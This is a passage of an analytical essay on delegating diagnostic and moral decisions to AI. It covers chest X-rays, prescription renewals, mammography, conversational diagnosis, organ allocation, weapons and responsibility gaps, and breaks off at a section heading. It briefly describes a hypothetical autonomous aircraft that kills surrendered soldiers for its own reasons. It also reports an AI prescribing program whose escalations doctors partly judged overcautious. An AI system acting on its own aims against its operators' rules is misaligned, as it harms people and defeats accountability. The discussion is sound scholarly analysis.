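About half the chest X-rays at Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands are normal, and a radiologist or trainee spends three or four minutes on each one. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, is designed to take over some of this work. Sectra, which bought Oxipit in April 2026, says on its product page, *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, that the software reports and signs off normal X-rays without a radiologist reading them and sends the rest to the radiologists' worklist. ChestLink was the first product of its kind to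 receive the European certificate required to sell it for autonomous use.

Even with the certificate, hospitals may not be able to use ChestLink without a doctor checking its results. Oxipit's *Transforming radiology workflows*, a case study of the Leiden hospital, reports that ChestLink could clear 15% to 20% of the hospital's X-rays with 99.9% sensitivity, based on about 20,000 images. At 23,000 chest X-rays a year, that would save roughly 170 to 310 hours of reading. But the hospital still has a doctor validate the results. Oxipit attributes this to Dutch medical law and the EU's AI Act, and says that radiologists were also worried about liability.

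In *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain that autonomous reporting is illegal in Britain because radiation regulations require a human operator to sign the final report. Britain has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. Nash and colleagues want regulators and the profession to agree on safety thresholds so that the government can amend the rule. They also point out that a report involves more than the image, since a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if her X-ray looks normal.

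The evidence on accuracy is good in places but uneven overall. RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays* (2023) describes a Danish study in which a commercial tool cleared 120 of 429 normal X-rays and flagged 99.1% of the abnormal ones. It missed one finding that the researchers classed as critical, a pneumonia that the hospital's own report had also missed. This caution meant that radiologists would still have had to read more than 92% of all the X-rays.

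*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of software that classifies chest X-rays on its own, and concludes that the software is ready for clinical use. The studies don't support so strong a conclusion. In an Indian study of about a million X-rays, the software sorted 99.8% of them by itself and was almost always right, but it missed 1,011 of the 3,033 abnormal ones. Only two of the 11 studies followed patients forward in time, and the larger is by Vasilev's own group in Moscow. It reports no false alarms among 575,549 X-rays but counts 45% of them as abnormal, although according to the review only 1% to 20% of chest X-rays usually show disease. The Moscow study probably counted every X-ray the software did not clear as abnormal, in which case its specificity of 100% means very little.

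Delegation also removes the usual way of catching errors. Radiologists who no longer see the X-rays cleared by the software cannot notice if it becomes less accurate, for example because the hospital bought a new scanner. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random selection of the cleared images. This would also give them some practice with normal X-rays, which trainees need to recognize abnormal ones.

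### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further than other American states by allowing software to renew prescriptions. Renewing a prescription requires a judgement related to diagnosis, namely that the patient's condition has not changed in a way that makes the drug unsuitable. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes the scheme. The patient confirms that she is in Utah, and a program made by Doctronic reviews her prescription history and asks her clinical questions. It then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. The scheme covers 190 common drugs and excludes pain medicines, ADHD drugs and injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the program is supposed to renew drugs in that class by itself.

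The first phase of this program was decision support, although some headlines described it as AI prescribing without doctors. Utah's AI office told the state's medical licensing board in April 2026 that doctors were reviewing every recommendation. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results the state has since released from the first five months. The program recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. The program escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and doctors thought 31% of these escalations were overcautious.

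Together, these figures mean that in about 6.5% of all cases, or one in 15, the program would have renewed a prescription that a doctor was not yet willing to renew. Many of those renewals might have been harmless, but the figure does not support the claim by one of Doctronic's founders that the program is "infinitely safer than a human doctor". The threshold of 250 renewals is also low for detecting rare harms. Even if doctors found no dangerous renewal among 250, they could rule out, with 95% confidence, only a rate above about 1.2%, according to the formula that Kalra and Paddock applied to driverless cars. Over 100,000 renewals, that could still mean more than 1,000 dangerous ones.

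The medical board asked the state to suspend the pilot. It had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and it argued that a renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, check for side effects and new drug interactions, and adjust the dose if necessary. In July, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the board still wanted the pilot halted. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, has separately warned that a vendor may substantially change a tool after a health system has accepted it, with much less scrutiny than the original received.

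The federal government has mostly not intervened. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in January 2025 would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber if the state permitted it and the FDA had authorized the system. LumineticsCore had to pass a trial against a fixed standard before any clinic could use it, whereas Utah chose to collect the evidence while patients used the service, with doctors as a temporary safeguard.

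### Mammograms

The best evidence that AI can take over part of a diagnostic task comes from MASAI, a randomized trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial, software scored the scans of about 53,000 women from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. A similar number of women had standard screening.

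The software therefore replaced the second reader for most women, but it cleared nobody by itself. Sweden delegated the decision about how much attention radiologists should give each scan, which reduced their reading workload by 44%, from two readings per woman to about 1.1. Radiologists using the software also found 29% more cancers, without more false positives.

Some of the extra cancers may be cases of overdiagnosis. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results and addresses this by counting interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women, 12% fewer than with standard screening. That is about 82 cancers compared with 93, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers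 had designed the trial to show that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse, and it did. The AI group also had 27% fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types and 21% fewer large ones, which is encouraging but involves even smaller numbers.

MASAI supports replacing one of two radiologists in a programme like Sweden's. No group in the trial had its scans read by the software alone, so the trial cannot show what the remaining radiologist contributed, or whether a hospital could safely rely on the software alone for the women at lowest risk.

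### Diagnosis by conversation

Language models have achieved their most impressive diagnostic results on written cases. In 2025 Microsoft reported on MAI-DxO, which has a language model act as a panel of doctors who ask questions and order tests. On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, its most accurate version reached the right diagnosis 85.5% of the time, while 21 experienced doctors averaged 20%. The doctors had to work without colleagues, reference books or the internet, and generalists rarely see such cases. Every case also had a diagnosis to find. Many patients in an ordinary clinic have nothing seriously wrong, and a system that kept looking for a disease would put them through needless tests.

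Google's AMIE has now talked to real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) had 100 adults describe their symptoms to it by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic. AMIE asked questions based on its current hypotheses, summarized what it had understood so that the patient could correct it, and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. A doctor watched each conversation live, ready to stop it if, for example, the patient was in danger or became very distressed. The doctor then corrected any errors with the patient.

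None of the supervisors had to stop a conversation. Eight weeks later, the researchers looked up each patient's final diagnosis and found that AMIE had listed it in 90% of cases and put it in its top three in 75%. Evaluators who did not know which answers came from AMIE found no significant difference between it and the clinicians in diagnosis or in the safety of treatment plans, but the clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

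The study is an advance on tests with actors, but it is a long way from supporting delegation. None of the 100 patients' conversations was stopped, but the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as 3%. The clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and anyone seeking help with their mental health. The comparison was also not entirely independent, because the clinicians received AMIE's list of diagnoses before they saw the patient, which may have improved their answers. They could also examine the patient, which AMIE could not do.

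The largest study in ordinary care tested AI Consult, a decision-support program that works in the background of a patient's electronic record and warns the clinician of possible mistakes. OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported the results in 2025. The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the program. However, the difference in how many patients later said they were no better was not statistically significant. Preventing errors may do patients little measurable good when most of them would have recovered anyway.

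### Whether a supervising doctor catches the machine's mistakes

Most of these systems depend on a doctor to correct the machine's mistakes, but experiments suggest that doctors often don't notice them. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists assessed about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong.

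Doctors can also fail to use a machine's advice when it is right. In a randomized trial that Ethan Goh and colleagues ran in 2024, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Half of the doctors used GPT-4, a language model that is now well out of date. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it. The trial shows that adding a person to an accurate machine can lower its accuracy. This doesn't mean patients would be better off without the doctor, since the doctors using GPT-4 were unfamiliar with it and much of the fact-gathering was already done in the written cases.

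The Kenyan study and MASAI had better results, perhaps because of how the work was divided. AI Consult gave its warning after the clinician had started to form her own view, and MASAI's software directed extra attention to the riskiest scans. In Utah, doctors reviewed a recommendation the program had already made, using information the program had gathered. Their 91% agreement could mean the program is usually right or that the reviewers tended to go along with it. The state could find out by mixing in some recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many the doctors catch, or by having a second group of doctors decide the same cases without seeing the program's answer.

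### What has allowed and blocked delegation

LumineticsCore is a counterexample to the idea in premise 2 that tasks are kept from machines because machines handle moral choices poorly. It is at most an implicit ethical agent, yet the FDA allowed it to decide without a doctor. It was enough that the task was narrow, that the software had been tested in a trial against a strict standard, and that a clinic can usually correct its mistakes. Its slow spread since then is probably due more to cameras, staff time and payment than to ethics, since few doctors in the literature on its use object to its moral abilities.

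The other systems have met different obstacles. European law and worries about liability have held back systems that read chest X-rays autonomously. Conversational systems lack evidence from enough patients, and no trial on the scale of MASAI has tested mammography without a radiologist. Utah waived the legal restrictions, and the medical board objected on grounds of clinical safety and the way the state had made the decision.

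Distrust is the better-supported explanation. Nash and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported the use of AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI. The survey does not show whether people doubted the software's accuracy, wanted someone to be answerable for mistakes or simply preferred a human doctor. Only some of these concerns are moral, and a machine that was better at ethical reasoning would not necessarily relieve any of them. A law that requires a human signature may also reflect the moral view that a person should answer for every diagnosis. If so, part of the obstacle in Britain is ethical, but it concerns who is responsible, and improving the software would not remove it.

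A selection effect also favours the premise. Developers have tried to automate the parts of diagnosis where values cause least trouble, such as deciding whether a patient should see a specialist or whether an X-ray is normal. People can set an acceptable error rate for these tasks in advance, and a patient who disagrees can usually ask for another examination. Nobody has let any of these systems choose between a longer life and a more comfortable one, so their history cannot show whether a machine's ethics would be the main obstacle to letting it make that choice.

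## Whether some moral decisions should stay with people

Premise 4 of the argument for delegation is that once machines handle a task's moral choices well, no other reason forbids giving them the task. Many people would reject this for decisions about who lives and who dies. Psychologists can test whether the public accepts machines making such decisions, but not whether the public is right, since a majority can be wrong about ethics, as majorities once were about slavery.

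### How strongly people object

Two years before their study of crash dilemmas, Bigman and Gray asked people in the United States and Canada about machines that make decisions in driving, law, medicine and war (*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, 2018). Each participant read about either a person or a machine making a decision, then rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that person or machine to make it. The table gives the average ratings from five studies of about 240 people each.

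| Decision | Machine | Person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death decisions while driving | 2.80 | 4.33 | 1.53 |
| Whether to release a prisoner on parole | 1.80 | 3.42 | 1.62 |
| Risky surgery on an injured child, who dies | 1.91 | 2.81 | 0.90 |
| The same surgery, which succeeds | 2.71 | 3.43 | 0.72 |
| A drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 1.69 | 2.97 | 1.28 |

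People found the machine less acceptable every time, even when the operation succeeded, so they weren't just expecting a worse result from it. The drone story described the computer as lacking compassion and the colonel as having plenty, which could have influenced the answers. But Bigman and Gray repeated the study without those descriptions and found a similar difference. The gap was smallest for surgery, though the stories differ in too many ways to show that people mind machines less in medicine.

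Participants also rated how well each decider could think and feel, and lower ratings of the machine were associated with lower acceptance of its decisions. Bigman and Gray therefore tried making the machine seem more emotional. Some participants heard it describe its feelings in an expressive voice, and others heard it say in a flat voice that it had none. Participants rated the expressive machine as more capable of feeling but found its decisions only slightly more acceptable (2.43 against 2.29), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

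### What changes their minds

More people accept the machine's involvement when it only advises. When Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about the child's surgery, 64 chose a doctor advised by the machine, 32 chose a doctor alone and 4 chose the machine.

Better performance also helps, but perhaps only when people can compare the machine directly with the alternative. When the doctor and the machine both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the machine. When the machine's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% chose it. But when each participant read about only one of them, raising its success rate from 75% to 95% made no significant difference, even though everyone had read that doctors average 75%.

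Research on medical AI led to a similar dispute. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) reported that people were less willing to use automated healthcare, would pay less for it, and were less sensitive to differences in performance when one of the providers was a machine. *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) re-examined three of these experiments, on skin cancer screening, emergency triage and pacemaker surgery. Participants had compared two providers on a scale from 1 to 7, with scores above 4 favouring the second. When the second was a machine with a much better record than the human, the average scores were between 5.48 and 5.97. When the machine's record was only slightly better, they were between 4.64 and 5.25.

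In a 2020 reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, Longoni and colleagues said they had meant that people weigh their resistance to medical AI against other considerations, so a large enough advantage could outweigh it. On that reading, the two teams largely agree. People see it as a drawback when a provider is a machine, but many will choose the machine if it is clearly better.

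Longoni and colleagues traced the resistance to a worry that a machine would overlook what is unusual about a patient. The resistance disappeared when the care seemed personalized, when it was for someone else, or when a human provider made the decision with the machine's support. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* describes a later analysis of more than 160 studies with similar findings. People preferred AI only when they thought it was more capable than a person and that the task needed no personal treatment. For example, they were reluctant to rely on it to diagnose skin cancer, despite its accuracy.

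Familiarity has a smaller effect. Three surveys in *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?* (Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2018) found that people were more willing to leave a decision to computers if they had heard of computers making that kind of decision. The researchers then had people read an article about kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors, and this moved opinion towards computers by about half a point on a five-point scale.

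Part of this effect may come from people assuming that machines already in use must work well. In a follow-up, Kramer and colleagues asked people to imagine learning that computers already coordinated these exchanges, which moved opinion 0.78 points towards computers. When the researchers added that there was not yet enough data to show whether computers did it better, opinion moved 0.29 points towards humans.

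The same surveys found that people were no more willing to let a computer make the decision when a human could override it. This is consistent with the preference for machines that only advise, because a machine that a person can overrule still makes the decision.

Aversion to AI may also be declining. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined results from 76,142 people over two decades and found a small average aversion, about a fifth of a standard deviation, which had almost disappeared in the most recent years. The aversion was stronger for transport and public safety than for business. Most of this research concerns consumer products, so it doesn't show that people now accept machines deciding on parole or drone strikes.

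Better ethics is the least tested of these influences. In four studies with 2,604 people, Myers and Everett (2025), *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, found that people trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones. They also distrusted advisers who gave utilitarian advice, which they expected from machines. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that an AI's moral recommendations influenced people about as much as social pressure from other people did, but only when the AI gave reasons. This partly supports the Andersons' view that a machine should be able to justify itself, although a machine can give persuasive reasons without having good ethics. Better ethics can also put people off, as it did the car buyers who preferred to be protected at pedestrians' expense.

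No experiment has compared the three influences directly. On the present evidence, a machine's better results change attitudes most, provided people see them alongside a human's. This is another reason to doubt premise 2, that the public is reluctant because machines have poor ethics.

### Acting for the right reasons

Some philosophers think people are right to object. In 2015 Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Jay Strawser gave an argument that would apply even to a machine that always did the right thing. They were writing about weapons, but the argument can be put more generally:

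1. A good moral decision requires the right reasons as well as the right answer.
2. Acting for a reason takes beliefs and desires, or at least the ability to see a fact as counting in favour of an action.
3. Machines have none of these.
4. A machine's moral decision is therefore always flawed in at least one respect, even if a good person would have done exactly the same.

Purves and colleagues support premise 1 mainly with the case of a racist who joins the army in a just war because the enemy belongs to an ethnic group he hates. He obeys the laws of war and kills only lawful targets. Most people would still be uneasy about sending him, and they take this to show that reasons matter as well as actions.

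The comparison between the soldier and a machine is weaker than it looks, because the soldier has terrible reasons while a machine, on the argument's own account, has none. People may also object to the soldier because they expect him to commit a crime as soon as obeying the law no longer serves his hatred. A machine can be unreliable too, but that is an empirical matter, and the argument is not about reliability.

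The Andersons reply that doing the right thing differs from being responsible for it. They accept that a machine would need intentions and free will to deserve praise or blame. But they say it only has to do what the situation morally requires and cite an acceptable principle to act correctly and justify the action. They add that a machine could take suffering into account without feeling anything, and that strong emotions often stop people from doing what they know is right.

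This reply does not refute premise 1, since a decision might still be better if the decider understood why it was right. But it shows that little follows from the conclusion, because advantages in other respects can outweigh a flaw in one. Few parents would prefer a driver who cared deeply but braked too late to a driverless car that stopped in time without appreciating why their child's life matters.

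Purves and colleagues also argued that no list of rules can capture moral judgement. This argument is weaker against today's language models, which learn from examples. But the philosophers also thought that good judgement needs moral imagination or experience, which they believed robots could never have.

### Standing behind a decision

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) asks readers to imagine Adam, whose father is in a coma. If the doctors do all they can, the father will probably live for another decade in poorer health. If they stop, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam installs an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, follows its advice and sleeps well. Sparrow thinks Adam's behaviour is a caricature of moral reasoning, although nobody would object if he used an app to calculate his mortgage payments.

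Sparrow's explanation, taken from the philosopher Raimond Gaita, has two premises. The first is that a moral dilemma belongs to the person who faces it. Someone else can do Adam's sums for him, but if Adam lets his father die and comes to think it was wrong, the remorse will be his. The second is that the weight of moral advice depends on who gives it. Someone who has been through a similar choice can have moral authority because her life shows that she understands what is at stake, whereas the same words printed on a tea towel would be banal. A machine has no such life and cannot feel remorse, so it has no moral authority and no dilemmas of its own. Sparrow concludes that machines cannot make ethical decisions, and that their designers and users really make those decisions.

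This explains well what is wrong with Adam, but it does not rule out delegation. Sparrow accepts that machines will act in morally charged situations and that their choices can have better or worse consequences. He concludes that designers and users remain responsible, and that if the ethical stakes are high enough, this may be a strong reason not to use AI.

Many decisions are also less personal than Adam's. A health authority that chooses a screening threshold sets policy for thousands of strangers, and it should be able to defend that policy to any of them, whoever is in charge. Patients could fairly complain if its reasoning depended on an official's life history. Sparrow's account fits a son at a bedside much better than it fits an institution that is supposed to be impartial.

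### Being owed a human decision

The remaining argument starts from the person who has to live, or die, with the decision. Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, raised it against autonomous weapons in 2013 and later developed it as an argument about dignity. A general version goes like this:

1. Someone whose life is at stake is owed consideration as an individual, and not only a correct result.
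2. To give her that, the decider must understand what she stands to lose and be able to respond if her case is unusual.
3. Only a person can do both.
4. Leaving the decision to a machine therefore wrongs her, even if the result is right.

European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents. The legal scholar Aziz Huq argued in 2020 that a general right to a human decision is hard to justify, because people can also be biased and difficult to question. He thought a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might protect people better.

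Premise 2 combines the ability to respond to unusual cases with an understanding of what death means, and the two need separate treatment. A machine might learn to respond to unusual cases, and a right of appeal to a person could deal with some of its failures. An understanding of death is harder to give a machine, but it is also harder to say how that understanding benefits the person affected if the decision would have been the same without it.

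The strongest reply is that outcomes for victims matter more than the decider's reasons or understanding. Suppose people make five fatal mistakes in every 1,000 cases and a machine makes two. Keeping the decision with people would lead to three more deaths in every 1,000 cases, and someone would have to explain to the families why human consideration was worth those deaths. This reply also applies to the arguments of Purves and colleagues and of Sparrow. It is persuasive when everyone agrees on what counts as a mistake, such as missing a cancer or hitting a child with a car. It is much less persuasive when people disagree about which outcome is right, and it always depends on evidence that the machine does better.

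### Allocating donor organs

The United States already allocates organs largely by formula. When a donor's lungs become available, a computer ranks patients by a score out of 100, under a system introduced in 2023. Up to 25 points depend on how urgently a patient needs the transplant and up to 25 on her chance of surviving five years after it. Children get 20 points, and patients who are hard to match because of their blood type, height or immune system get up to 15. Another 10 depend on how easily the organ can reach the patient, and five go to people who have been living donors. A surgeon can turn down an offer for her own patient but cannot give the lungs to someone else.

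The people who wrote the formula had reasons for putting children first and published them, so Purves and colleagues' objection has little force here, even though the formula itself doesn't understand those reasons. People also have a poor record of making these decisions themselves. In the 1960s, a committee in Seattle decided which patients would get scarce places on dialysis, considering factors such as income and church membership. Although its members could act for moral reasons and stand behind their choices, critics accused them of favouring people like themselves.

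A formula can also be unfair. The one Britain introduced in 2018 for allocating donor livers counts only the life a patient is expected to gain over the next five years, which leaves out most of the benefit to someone young. Critics say this has put younger patients at a disadvantage. The remedy is to change what the formula counts, but patients and doctors can argue for that only if they know how it works.

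Kramer and colleagues chose kidney exchange for their experiments partly because people were, on average, unsure whether humans or computers should run it. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study on kidney allocation, reports that most participants wanted a human to make the final decision, though it lists only six, out of at least 20, who said so. Some participants feared that AI would lack empathy, while others welcomed its objectivity.

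The objections are stronger at an earlier stage, when a transplant team decides whether to put a patient on the waiting list. The team may have to judge whether she will keep taking her medicine or has enough help at home, and she should be able to explain her circumstances to someone who can respond. A mistake is also worse than a false alarm in eye screening, because a specialist can correct the false alarm, while a patient who never gets on the list may die.

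### Predicting what an incapacitated patient would want

When a patient cannot decide for herself and has left no instructions, doctors usually ask a relative what she would have chosen. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives and other surrogates predicted patients' choices correctly only 68% of the time. Annette Rid and David Wendler therefore proposed a patient preference predictor, a statistical model that would estimate what a patient wants from the wishes of similar people. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalized version, a language model trained on the patient's writing and other records. As of 2025, both were still research proposals.

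Such a program could help Adam work out what his father would have wanted, which is a difficult question of fact, and Sparrow accepts that facts can help in a moral decision. It would not settle the moral question of what Adam should do if his father's wishes conflict with saving three strangers. The program might also spare families some distress, since Wendler and Rid found that making these decisions places an emotional burden on at least a third of surrogates.

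However, a prediction based on other people's preferences can fail to respect the patient even when it is accurate on average. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin has compared relying on such predictions to convicting someone on statistics alone. Suppose 80% of people of a certain age and religion would refuse a ventilator. A program that recommended refusal for all of them would be right more often than the average relative, but one patient in five would die against her wishes because of what other people prefer. A model trained on the patient's own words would partly answer this objection, although what she wrote at 40 may not reflect what she wants at 80.

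The predictor's mistakes would also be hard to discover. Researchers can test it on people who are well enough to answer questions about hypothetical illnesses, but those people may change their minds when they become ill. The patient may never recover enough to say the predictor was wrong. This makes the case against delegation stronger than it is for eye screening, where a later examination can reveal what the software missed.

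There is usually time for a relative or doctor to make the decision with help from a program that predicts what the patient would want. But the relative may not judge independently of the program. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* suggests that a machine that gives reasons can sway people much as a group of people would. A hospital could reduce this risk by asking for the relative's view before showing them the prediction. The program would be most useful for a patient with no relative or friend to ask, since the decision would otherwise often fall to a doctor who has never heard the patient speak.

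### Choosing human targets in war

Some defensive weapons already fire without a person approving each shot. The Phalanx gun on American warships can detect and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. There is less public evidence of weapons selecting and attacking people on their own. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator, but it did not establish that one had selected and killed anyone on its own.

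The rules leave room for autonomous weapons. American policy, which the Department of Defense revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this does not necessarily mean that a person must approve every target. The International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a non-binding UN General Assembly resolution to continue talks on the subject.

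All three arguments are stronger for weapons that select their own targets than for driving or screening. When a car kills someone, something has gone wrong, but a weapon that selects and kills a person has done what its designers intended, so it matters much more whether anyone had a good reason to kill that particular person. She has not agreed to the machine's use, as a patient can, and has no chance to appeal. She may also be wounded or trying to surrender, in which case the attack would be unlawful. Even when the target is lawful, someone has to judge whether the military advantage justifies the likely civilian deaths. Sparrow points out that this judgement depends heavily on context, and there is no agreed scale for comparing the two.

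The reply about outcomes is still partly convincing. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could behave better than soldiers because they do not panic or want revenge. He cites a 2006 survey of American forces in Iraq, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. If autonomous weapons killed far fewer civilians than soldiers do, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths, and its supporters would have to weigh those deaths against the dignity of the people being targeted.

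But nobody has published evidence for autonomous weapons comparable to Waymo's crash record. Such evidence would be difficult to collect, because armies keep their data secret and often cannot tell who was a civilian, and enemies would try to deceive the machines. Until someone can show that these weapons make civilians safer, the reply gives armies a reason to study the question but not to let machines choose whom to kill.

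Requiring a person to approve each target may not be enough to meet the objections either. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported that Israeli officers had often spent about 20 seconds on each person a program called Lavender marked as a militant, mainly checking that the target was male. The Israeli military disputed the account and said its analysts examine targets independently. If the report is accurate, Lavender officially supported officers' decisions, but 20 seconds was too little time for them to weigh the reasons for killing someone or honestly stand behind the judgement. For a person to make the decision, an army would have to give the officer enough time and information to reach a different conclusion from the machine's, and the authority to act on it.

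## Who is morally responsible when a delegated decision causes harm

When a doctor misses a cancer, the patient can ask what the doctor saw and whether the doctor should have done better. If software makes the decision alone, there may be nobody who can answer and perhaps nobody who deserves blame, a problem philosophers call a responsibility gap.

### Four kinds of responsibility

Suppose a van's brakes fail without warning and the van hits a cyclist. The driver caused the harm, and she is answerable for it because the cyclist can fairly ask her what happened and whether she had maintained the van properly. If she had, she is not blameworthy, since it would be unfair to resent or punish her. Someone may still owe the cyclist redress, such as compensation, and the law can require this without finding anyone blameworthy.

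Delegating a decision to a machine may leave a gap in one kind of responsibility but not in another. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, lists the gaps that the European expert group on automated vehicles identified. After a crash, there may be nobody to explain it, nobody to blame or nobody to pay. Before a crash, there may be nobody with a duty to prevent it, or nobody inclined to take that duty seriously. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024) notes that philosophers in this debate often mean different things by "responsibility", so some of them disagree less than they appear to.

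Most of the debate is about blame, which traditionally has two conditions. The control condition is that the person could choose freely among suitable alternatives. The knowledge condition is that she knew the relevant facts, or should have known them.

Two cases show how hard it can be to find someone who meets both conditions. The first comes from *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021). Jacinta is travelling in her self-driving car, which avoids a traffic jam by turning down a street beside a park. A child runs out from behind parked cars. The sensors take a few seconds to detect the child because of the striped shadows of the trees. The car then signals Jacinta to take over, but she has too little time, and the car hits the child.

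The second case is a hypothetical missed diagnosis. Ruth has diabetes, and her clinic uses software to screen her eyes without a doctor. The photographs are clear, the staff follow the instructions, and the software has met its targets in a trial. It recommends that Ruth come back in a year. But she has serious retinal disease, and she loses much of her sight before the next appointment.

### Matthias on machines that learn

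*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. The owner can learn from the operating manual what the machine will do, which gives her control over it. Someone who burns her house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

Machines that learn while they work upset this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower adapt to traffic, and one strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The building's managers did nothing wrong. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. An engineer could not have found the fault by reading the program either, because a neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights.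 A machine that learns by trial and error must also make some errors to improve.

So neither party had enough control or knowledge to deserve blame. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or find a new way to deal with the gap. He rejected having an expert check every decision. One of his examples was a program that looks for lung cancer cells in places with no experienced pathologist. If an expert were available to check its results, nobody would need the program.

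Some parts of the argument have held up better than others. Companies normally stop medical software from learning any further before they sell it, and they can test each new version of a car's software before installing it. The machine they release is therefore the one they tested, although people still can't interpret its weights.

Matthias was also too quick to dismiss statistical knowledge. He wrote that knowing how 97% of lifts perform does not help to assign responsibility, because it guarantees nothing about a particular lift. But people can deserve blame without knowing whom they will hurt, as when someone throws bricks off a roof into a crowded street. In its trial, the eye-screening software LumineticsCore missed about one in eight people with more than mild disease, so anyone who sells or uses it knows that it will miss some patients like Ruth. They may be right to use it anyway,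 but they have full control over that decision.

### Sparrow's war crime

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) describes a case that is harder to treat as an accident. An autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It kills them for a reason of its own, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because it malfunctioned or mistook them for a threat. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should face one when a machine does it.

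The programmers would be to blame if they had been negligent. But if they warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, the army accepted the risk. More importantly, a machine that learns and chooses for itself may do things its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer accepts a similar risk whenever she orders artillery fire, and she is responsible if a shell lands in the wrong place. But a shell doesn't choose its target. Sparrow argues that if the aircraft really does, blaming the officer means blaming her for a decision she did not control.

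The remaining candidate for blame is the machine. People could blame it only if they could punish it, and punishment requires suffering that others could take seriously enough to feel remorse if the machine proved innocent. A machine that could suffer like that would be a moral person, so armies would have no reason to prefer its death to a soldier's.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for a commander to control fully but too immature to bear the blame. He believes a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. He thinks requiring human approval for each attack would help only for a time, because combat is becoming too fast for it.

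This conclusion depends on the machine having aims of its own. Sparrow accepts that if a weapon is merely unpredictable, it may be similar enough to artillery that the officer is responsible. Jacinta's car and Ruth's software are unpredictable but have no aims of their own. Those who put them to work, mainly the car's manufacturer and the clinic, are in the officer's position. The premise about just wars does not apply here either, since few people think a road system is unjust unless someone is to blame for every death on it.

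### Tracing the harm to the people who delegated

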